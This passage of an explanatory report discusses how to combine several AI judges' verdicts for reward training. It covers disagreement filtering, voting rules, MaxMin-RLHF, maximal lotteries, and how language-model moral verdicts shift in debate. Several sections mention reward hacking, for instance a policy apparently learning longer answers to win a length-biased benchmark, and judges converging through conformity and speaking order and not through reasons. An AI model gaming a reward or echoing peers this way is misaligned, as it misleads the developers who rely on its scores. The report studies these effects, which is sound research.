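Judges can also supply preference labels for methods such as DPO. *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose called Donkey, with 10,000 pairs of good answers to open-ended prompts. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and they differ mainly in style and detail. The two judges, the reward models Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, agreed on only 63% of the pairs, whereas reward models typically agree on 80–90% of pairs in older datasets.

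The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B-it, on different sets of labels and averaged its scores on two chat benchmarks:

| Labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both judges agree | 6,000 | 55.86 |
| Skywork-Reward alone | 6,000 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM alone | 6,000 | 51.95 |
| Skywork-Reward alone | 10,000 | 56.40 |
| ArmoRM alone | 10,000 | 54.65 |
| Agreed pairs, plus random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.62 |

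With equal amounts of training data, labels on which both judges agreed were clearly better than either judge's own labels. But both judges have to label all 10,000 pairs to find the 6,000 on which they agree, so a developer could instead train on one judge's labels for all 10,000. Compared with that, training on the agreed labels scored slightly higher than the two judges' average (55.5) and slightly lower than the better judge.

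Each pair has only two possible labels, so the judges gave opposite labels on the pairs they disputed. Training on ArmoRM's labels for these pairs worked no better than training on random ones, while Skywork-Reward's labels raised the average by 1.8 points over random labels. That gain came entirely from Arena-Hard, where the researchers used a win rate that doesn't correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, the model trained on all of Skywork-Reward's labels scored 48.2, against 52.2 for the model trained on agreed pairs. Its answers were also about 15% longer, so part of what it learned from the disputed labels may have been to write longer answers.

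Requiring more judges to agree lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. With three judges, 4,000 pairs remained and the score fell from 52.2 to 50.8. With four, 3,000 pairs remained and it fell to 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the decline to the shortage of data.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filtered much more strictly. They gave the same model, Qwen3-8B, three rubrics, for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and kept an answer only if all three scores were high or all three were low. Only 3.45% of answers passed. Training on these gave 7.50 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, compared with 7.18 for the same number of answers chosen by the helpfulness evaluator alone and 7.41 for the untrained model. Part of the gain may come from the contrast between good and bad examples, because the consensus set had nearly equal numbers of each, while the single-evaluator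 run used the answers with the highest helpfulness scores. The researchers also didn't train on answers chosen by either of the other two evaluators alone, so the best single evaluator is unknown.

### What dropping disputes does to value questions

Medical and scientific rubrics mostly list facts an answer should contain or advice it should give, which are not value judgements. If two judges disagree about whether an answer mentions a drug interaction, one of them is wrong, so dropping that answer removes an unreliable reward. The same reasoning applies to grammar correction. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared AI labels with human verdicts on pairs where people reached a consensus. The labels matched the human verdict 77.4% of the time when three AI judges were unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they were split.

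When judges disagree about an answer to a value question, people's values often differ on it too. Suppose two judges rate four answers to the man whose colleague pads her expenses. Judge A cares most about honesty towards the employer, and judge B about fairness to the colleague.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Push with a plain average | Push after dropping disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report her | 5 | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
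| Talk to her first | 2 | 5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| "It depends on your situation" | 4 | 4 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Insults the man for asking | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The push is the answer's average rating minus the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With a plain average, training encourages both substantive answers, but less than the vague one. After dropping disputes, it encourages only the vague one. Dropping disputes isn't neutral between taking a position and avoiding one, because the policy then learns only from uncontested answers, and on a contested question these may say very little.

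If the judges label pairs instead, and the pairs they disagree on are removed, the comparison between reporting and talking never enters the training data. The policy's answer then depends on the starting model and on what it generalises from the uncontested pairs. The starting model already favours some values over others. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on real moral dilemmas and found that the models tended to follow majority opinion and drew on a narrower set of values. Removing the contested pairs would leave that tendency uncorrected.

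Dropping disputes can also discard a justified objection. Liu and colleagues warn that one judge may correctly flag a safety problem that the others miss, and something similar happened with the bone marrow question. The rubric had already settled the ethical issue, and the DeepSeek judge applied it correctly. But because GPT-4o-mini disagreed, the policy received no penalty for arguing that adults may override the child. In four runs with this pair of judges, the method dropped about 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek had. Most of these disputes seem to come from one judge being more lenient than the other, rather than from random error or different values. Adjusting for each judge's usual strictness before comparing their ratings might have kept some of these answers.

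A developer could send disputed value questions to people, or reward answers that set out the competing views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach. Its reward uses a text-similarity model, rather than a panel of judges, to measure how many distinct perspectives an answer covers. For the expenses question, this could favour an answer that explains the case for reporting the colleague and for talking to her over one that only says "it depends".

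### Training runs on moral questions

Several groups have trained models on moral reasoning, each using a single source of judgement. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) used rubrics from MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, and took the reward from one small judge because calling GPT-5 throughout training would have cost too much. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the moral reasoning of models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers hadn't validated its scores against human moral judgements. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the policy judged its own moral arguments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of judges, but it covered medicine and science, and the panel only checked policies that had been trained against one judge.

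No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on value judgements from several separate judges and compared it with policies trained on each judge alone. Such an experiment would need several training seeds, since the gains in medicine were only a few points. It would also need to report results separately for questions people agree on and questions they don't. Otherwise, a method that dropped every moral dispute could improve its average score on the easy questions while teaching the policy to avoid the hard ones.

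## Which rule should combine the evaluators' verdicts?

Anyone who trains on several evaluators needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and the choice of rule alone can decide which answer wins. Suppose five evaluators score three answers to the man whose colleague pads her expenses. Answer A tells him to report her, B tells him to talk to her first, and C says it depends on his situation.

| Evaluator | A | B | C |
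|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Lowest | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Pairwise majority picks A, because evaluators 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to B and C. The mean picks B. A rule that uses only the lowest score picks C.

B's mean is high because of evaluator 4. In total, B scores six points more than A. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 each score A one point above B, while evaluator 5 scores B one point above A and evaluator 4 scores B eight points above A. If evaluator 4 kept the same order but used a narrower range, giving A 4.4, B 6 and C 5, A would win with a mean of 5.48 to B's 5.40. Evaluator 4 may care more about the question than the others do, or may just tend to give extreme scores.

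One remedy is to standardize each evaluator's scores before combining them, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A then wins by 0.30 to 0.21. But this also erases any real difference in how much the evaluators care. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't replace this step, because it comes after the scores have been combined.

As with ensembles of reward models, the lowest-score rule requires a shared zero point. If evaluator 5 is simply strict and a developer corrects for this by adding three points to all of that evaluator's scores, B's lowest score rises to 6 and B beats C. The mean requires only that the gaps between scores be comparable. Pairwise majority requires neither a shared zero point nor comparable gaps, because it uses only each evaluator's ranking.

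### Majorities that contradict themselves

Relying on order alone causes other problems. Suppose one evaluator ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that in RLHF, chance would probably give one of the options a slightly higher reward, and training would then push the policy towards it.

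Voting rules deal with such cycles in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

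The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such trouble. He considered rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only the voters' preferences between those two. Any such rule must always copy the same voter's ranking. Theorists usually give up the pairwise condition. Borda violates it, which is why adding a third answer could reverse the order of the first two. Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. Averaging scores meets all his conditions without copying one voter, but only if the scores are on a common scale.

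Majorities can also contradict one another when evaluators judge the reasons for a verdict separately. Suppose three evaluators agree that the man should report his colleague if and only if she padded her expenses deliberately and the company would treat her fairly.

| Evaluator | Deliberate? | Fair treatment? | Report her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
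| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can easily happen with a panel that works from a rubric. The reward favours telling him to report her if the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion, but it favours the opposite if the vote is on the judges' overall verdicts.

### Borda, paraphrases and unanimous preferences

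A Bradley-Terry reward model that can give every answer its own score ranks answers by Borda count. In the table of five evaluators, A and B tie under Borda because each wins 60% of its comparisons. A developer who first reduced the votes on each pair to a majority label, a step that looks like data cleaning, would break the tie. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. A wins two and B wins one, so A comes first.

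A paraphrase can also break the tie. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of B that every evaluator ranks just below the original. B now wins 73% of its comparisons and A still wins 60%, so B comes first. Language models often produce near-copies, so the reward could depend on how many versions of the same advice are in the sample. The survey describes a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though the developer must still decide how similar is too similar.

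Real reward models can't give every answer its own score, because they have to generalise from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked whether two basic requirements survive this restriction:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the reward model adopts it.

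They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same holds for a broad class of similar training losses, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking.

A simpler example than the one in their proof shows how a reward model can fail to reflect a preference that every rater shares. Suppose answers to the grieving user differ only in frankness and warmth. For 60% of raters, each unit of frankness adds 10 points to an answer's value and each unit of warmth subtracts 1, because they find it slightly cloying. For the other 40%, warmth adds 10 and frankness subtracts 1. Nearly all the training pairs differ by one unit of one feature. In those pairs, the franker answer gets 60% of the votes when frankness differs, and the warmer answer gets 40% when warmth differs. The fitted weights are therefore about +0.405 for frankness and −0.405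 for warmth.

Suppose a new answer is one unit franker and two units warmer than another. The first group values it 8 points more and the second group 19 points more, so everyone prefers it. The reward model still scores it 0.405 lower (0.405 − 2 × 0.405), because it was trained on votes that counted mild irritation and strong approval equally.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Halpern and colleagues' survey reports that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure of unanimity to richer types of reward model. Ge and colleagues also proved that no such linear rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference in each pair of answers. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both requirements. It favours answers that win many head-to-head contests, while protecting unanimous preferences.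 *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gets a similar guarantee from a linear programme. The method removes enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but never removes a unanimous one.

These guarantees concern only the order of the answers, while training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

### Protecting the worst-off

The lowest-score rule has a moral defence in the egalitarian view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to groups of raters.

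They began with a proof about what a single reward model does to each group. If the model learns from a mixture of groups, the distance between its parameters and those that would suit one group is at least

ε · (1 − group's share of the data) / (4D),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the features. With two groups in a ratio of ten to one, the bound is ten times larger for the minority. A further theorem turns this distance into a minimum loss for the group after training.

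Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but part of the difficulty affects any single policy, because no policy can be best for two groups that want incompatible answers. MaxMin-RLHF also trains only one policy, but it divides the loss between the groups differently.

The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group of raters that the current policy serves worst and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

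In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 training users, split into two groups with contrasting preferences. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42%, which is worse than chance, while its accuracy on the majority's rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The method sorted all the users into the correct groups within four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups. The first figure in each cell is for the larger group in the 10:1 runs and the second is for the smaller one.

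| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority without hurting the majority. That is encouraging, but the test had only 50 prompts, and the groups' preferences may not have conflicted much. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. It is harder to satisfy both groups when they disagree about whether to report a colleague.

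With AI judges, this rule may give a veto to an evaluator that represents a neglected group, or to a badly calibrated judge that scores every answer low. Human raters who understood the rule could gain influence by giving low scores to every answer except their favourite.

### Lotteries over answers

A language model doesn't have to give the same answer every time, so a rule can choose probabilities instead of a winner. Let M(x, y) be the share of evaluators who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every rival set q,

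Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0.

If we draw one answer from p and another from any rival lottery, then on average at least as many evaluators prefer the first answer as prefer the second. In the three-evaluator cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, the lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against a rival that always answers A, B loses by one vote and C wins by seven, so the average margin is (7/11) × (−1) + (1/11) × 7 = 0. The average margins against B and C are also zero.

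If one answer beats every other head to head, a maximal lottery always picks it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this makes maximal lotteries a better target than RLHF. They also cite a proof that the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies still can.

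Maximal lotteries don't give minorities a proportional share of the answers. In the table of five evaluators, A beats both rivals by three votes to two, so the policy would always tell the man to report his colleague. The lottery mixes answers when majorities form a cycle or tie exactly. A developer who wants a 60 to 40 split among raters to produce a 60 to 40 split among answers needs a different rule.

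*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) offers a way to train towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each answer a single score. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that are preferred to the other's. At the game's Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this approach leads to maximal lotteries.

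In the main algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the starting model. The paper proves that the algorithm converges in a simplified setting where the policy has a separate probability for every answer, and tests a neural-network version on text summarisation.

### How much can comparisons lose?

Even a rule with attractive properties can serve people badly on average, because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss in average utility can be. In their model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. People choose between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably their choices follow their utilities. A method's distortion is the best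 achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, given unlimited data and the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, meaning that the policy always achieves the best possible average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable because the probability curve flattens out as the difference in utility grows. Suppose s is 5, a quarter of people would gain 1 point of utility from answer x instead of y, and the rest would lose 0.2. People in the first group vote for x 99.3% of the time, and people in the second vote against it 73.1% of the time. Each person in the first group has five times as much at stake but only about twice the effect on the result, so x gets only about 45% of the votes even though it would raise average utility by 0.10.

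The table gives the bounds for large s. The right-hand column covers training that must keep the policy within a set distance of the starting model.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | At least about s, at most in proportion to s² | Grows at least exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

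Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee here. The exact lower bound on any method's distortion is (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)). At s = 5, this is 2.53, so for any method there is some population in which the best policy would provide about two and a half times the average utility that the method achieves. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion with limited drift can be arbitrarily large for any s.

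These are worst cases, and real populations may lose far less. They also describe the average outcome, which may be good even when a small group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups.

Collecting more comparisons from each evaluator would help, just as repeating questions helps to distinguish groups with firm views from people who waver. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then apply any welfare rule, including an egalitarian one. This is easy with AI judges, which can compare as many pairs as the developer likes. But the developer also has to choose a rule that uses the extra information. For Borda and maximal lotteries, the lower bound of about s/2 still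 holds when each person makes many comparisons.

### A predicted preference for each person

Two systems from Google DeepMind help small groups of people find a statement they can agree on. Both predict each person's preferences separately and then apply a rule to combine the predictions, rather than fitting one reward model to everybody.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups. Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the group's opinions and wrote 16 possible consensus statements. A reward model then predicted, from each person's written opinion, how much that person would agree with each statement. The system combined the predictions using a formula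 from welfare economics:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

Here u is a person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much the formula favours dissatisfied people. The formula gives the mean at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α grows. For the five evaluators, C's value is 5 at every α because all its scores are equal. B's value falls from 6.2 at α = 0 to 5.36 at α = 2 and 4.95 at α = 3, which is below C's. The choice of α can therefore decide whether the man is told to talk to her or told that it depends.

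The system worked well when it used the mean. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with its statement in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% when the same model wrote statements without the selection step. Participants preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. When the system left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected what particular people had written.

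Changing the welfare formula, however, made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared the mean, the product of the scores and the lowest score, and no rule did best by its own standard. In the one comparison that was clearly different from chance, the statement chosen by the mean pleased the least satisfied person more than the one chosen by the lowest score. The researchers suggest that the mean was already helping dissenters. Another possible reason is that the rules can choose only from statements the model writes. If all 16 are compromises, different rules will tend to pick similar ones, and errors in the predicted scores could hide any remaining difference.

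*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system's successor, the Habermas Machine, which uses ranked voting. It turns the predicted scores into a ranking for each person and holds a simulated election. The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then writes revised versions for another vote.

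A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, identifies the rule as the Schulze method and explains the change. Adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The five-evaluator table shows the same problem in evaluator 4.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In the first main cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of an issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after they used the machine. Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

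People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Since the voting rule was the same in both rounds, the extra weight probably came from the minority's criticisms of the first statement. The initial majority still grew more often (in 29–32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20–26%).

The election's fairness depends on how accurately the ballots are predicted. The essay warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, which would in effect miscount their votes. It proposes showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. A reply on the Communications of the ACM blog, *Computation and Deliberation*, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships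 involved in deliberation. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if a group holds false beliefs, it may produce a popular statement that repeats them. Real people voted on the statements and could reject a bad prediction, but they couldn't do so if a developer used the predicted votes directly as a reward.

### Is choosing a rule already a value judgement?

Depending on the rule, the same five sets of scores can lead to the man being told to report his colleague, to talk to her first, or that it depends. One could object that whoever picks the rule therefore makes the moral decision, and the evaluators only supply the scores. Voting on the rule doesn't solve this, because the vote also needs a rule for combining the ballots.

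Conitzer and colleagues' case for social choice theory suggests that developers can't avoid choosing a rule, since even a single reward model combines people's preferences in some way. If the rule is explicit, others can at least examine and criticise it.

Another reply is that people can compare rules by their general properties. A developer who adopts ranked voting because it ignores exaggerated scores has made a value judgement about fairness, but hasn't decided what to say about padded expenses. This is convincing only if the developer chooses the rule before seeing which answers win. Otherwise the developer can easily try several rules and find a principled reason for the one that gives the preferred result.

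A rule can also return more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest multi-winner rules, which choose a small set of answers that together reflect what the voters want. But someone still has to decide how many views to include and which to exclude as too marginal or harmful.

How far the objection applies depends on which of Coyne's roles the evaluators have. If they supply evidence about a fact, the developer can test different rules against known answers and keep the most accurate one. A language model outvoted by four others has no right to a share of the outcome, and the only reason to count its verdict is that it may be correct. If each evaluator stands for a group of people, the groups' claims to a fair say matter, and so do their sizes. Equal votes for five judges would then be fair only if the groups deserved equal weight.

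A developer can measure how much the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to the same scores. When the rules all pick the same answer, as they might with Bakker and colleagues' consensus statements, the choice hardly matters. When they disagree on a prompt, the developer could refer it to people entitled to decide, since more scores from the same judges won't show which rule is right.

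## What happens to moral judgements when language models discuss them?

An aggregation rule combines the evaluators' verdicts without changing them, but deliberation can change the verdicts first. Suppose one judge prefers the answer that tells the man to report his colleague, and another points out that the colleague may have misread the company's expenses policy. If the first judge had overlooked this, it now has a good reason, which no voting rule could have supplied, to prefer a gentler answer.

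Human groups sometimes benefit from discussion. *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, cites a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that discussed a question and agreed on an answer did better than large crowds of people answering separately. Early experiments with language models also reported gains from discussion on maths and reasoning, but *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites later work that traced most of these gains to majority voting.

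### Groups that accept more harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas from moral psychology. Working alone, each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, and each copy privately gave a final rating.

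The groups accepted more harm than models did alone in personal dilemmas, where someone must directly hurt one person to help several, for example by pushing him to his death. The shift was 0.594 on the logit scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by e^0.594, or about 1.8. A model that gave an act a rating of 5 or higher 40% of the time when alone would do so about 55% of the time in a group. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. All six models shifted, by between 0.57 (GPT-4.1) and 1.65 (Gemma 3), though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

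Human groups also accept more harm than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributes this entirely to people paying more attention to consequences in groups, not to their respecting moral rules less. The models differed from people and from one another. Groups of GPT-4.1 and groups of Llama 3.3 both became more willing to break a rule when this produced the best outcome, but the Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcome. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. For instance, the paper reports that the models taken together showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare in groups, yet most of its separate estimates of this change for the six models are negative.

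The ratings moved in a consistent direction even though the members of each group were copies of one model, with no differences in knowledge or values to share. A utilitarian might welcome the shift anyway. The solo models didn't get six rounds to reconsider, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the other copies.

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) also found that groups often gave more extreme moral ratings than single models, and that the single models' ratings didn't reliably predict the groups'. Six models discussed each of 90 statements about harm and impartiality for four rounds. The researchers also reversed each statement together with its rating scale, which should have left the scores unchanged. Most models' scores for accepting harm moved a lot, sometimes to the other side of neutral. Some views that shift in discussion may therefore not have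 been very settled beforehand.

### Closer to people or further away?

Todorov and colleagues compared the verdicts of a group of language models with human ones on 1,000 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Five models from different developers voted privately and, if they disagreed, discussed the dilemma for up to five rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 36.4% to 94.7%. Models that started in the minority had about 27 times higher odds of changing their vote than those in the majority.

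The researchers calculated how much each attribute, such as a person's age, affected the chance of being spared, and compared this with the human figure. The average gap between models and people grew from 0.209 for the initial votes to 0.315 for the collective decisions. The gap for species grew most, from 0.030 to 0.368, because the models' strong preference for saving humans over animals became nearly absolute when they decided as a group.

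However, discussion may have changed the individual models less than these figures suggest. The 0.209 comes from pooling all five models' votes, so biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The average gap for individual models was 0.277 before discussion and 0.313 after. One model, Qwen, accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other four fell from 0.318 to 0.311.

Majority voting alone also makes preferences more extreme. If five independent models each spare the human 80% of the time, their majority does so 94% of the time. Todorov and colleagues compared the collective decisions with the pooled votes, not with a simple majority of those votes. Their results show that discussion removed the variety that had made the pooled votes resemble human choices, but not that it made most of the models' preferences less like those of humans. The human figures also come from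 people who decided alone, and people might shift in discussion too.

### Inertia, conformity and speaking order

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 posts about everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. In debates of up to four rounds, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether the poster, the other side, both or neither was at fault, or ask for more information.

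When two models answered simultaneously in each round, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28–41% of debates. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the other model. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. The two models agreed on 66% of cases when they answered separately, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after seeing its answer than without seeing it.

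Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. It gives each possible verdict v a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

score(v) = the model's general preference for v + the effect of the dilemma + α (if the model chose v last time) + γ_prev · (votes for v in earlier rounds) + γ_within · (votes for v so far in this round).

Here α measures inertia and the two γ terms measure conformity. The table shows how much each multiplies the odds of choosing v:

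| Model | Chose v last time | Each vote for v in earlier rounds | Each vote for v so far in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would blame the author 20% of the time in its first answer. If one earlier speaker has just blamed the author, the figure rises to about 70% for GPT-4.1 but stays at about 20% for Claude. With two such speakers, it reaches 95% for GPT-4.1.

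The quality of the arguments can't easily explain this pattern, because GPT-4.1 read Claude's explanations in both formats. It usually agreed with them when it had not yet given its own verdict, but almost never did afterwards. A developer who ran such a debate would get different moral verdicts by changing the order of the speakers. In debates among all three models, over 70% of cases ended by clearing the author when GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

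The researchers also labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When a debate moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when the models never agreed. This could be the result of persuasion or of one model simply adopting the other's verdict, since it would still have to justify that verdict and would probably cite the values that support it. The three models are also fairly old and didn't reason before answering, and each debate ran only once.

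### A reason or a show of hands?

A judge can change its verdict because of an argument, because it has seen how others voted, or just because someone asked it to answer again. The moral experiments above can't separate these causes, but two experiments on factual questions can, at least partly.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam-style multiple-choice questions. They analysed 1,040 disputed questions, which gave 5,200 cases across the five copies. Each copy answered these questions again under three separate conditions, each time starting from its original answer: reconsidering alone, seeing only the other copies' answers, and seeing those answers with reasons.

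In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Of the cases that survived this test, 29% switched to another copy's answer after seeing only the answers. In a further 487 cases, the copy held firm in both conditions and switched only when it saw reasons. The table sorts the changes by what it took to produce them:

| What it took | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
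|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| Seeing others' answers | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Seeing others' reasons | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

The changes that required reasons did slightly more harm than good. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after the exchange of reasons and after private reconsideration, but private reconsideration used far fewer tokens. The categories are somewhat imprecise, since a copy that gave the same answer twice might have changed it on a third attempt without any influence. On another benchmark, identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22% of pairs.

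In Shu (2026), *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven judges from different providers decided whether pieces of code were correct. They voted blind, then held three rounds of debate in which they saw one another's verdicts and short extracts from the reasoning. On the 291 items with usable answers throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. When a judge changed its verdict and its peers weren't evenly split, it moved towards their majority 96% of the time.

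Shu then reran the first round of debate with different parts removed. On the 280 items usable in every version, the judges reached these levels of unanimity:

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the first blind vote) | 43.2% |
| A request to take a second look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Their peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
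| Their peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

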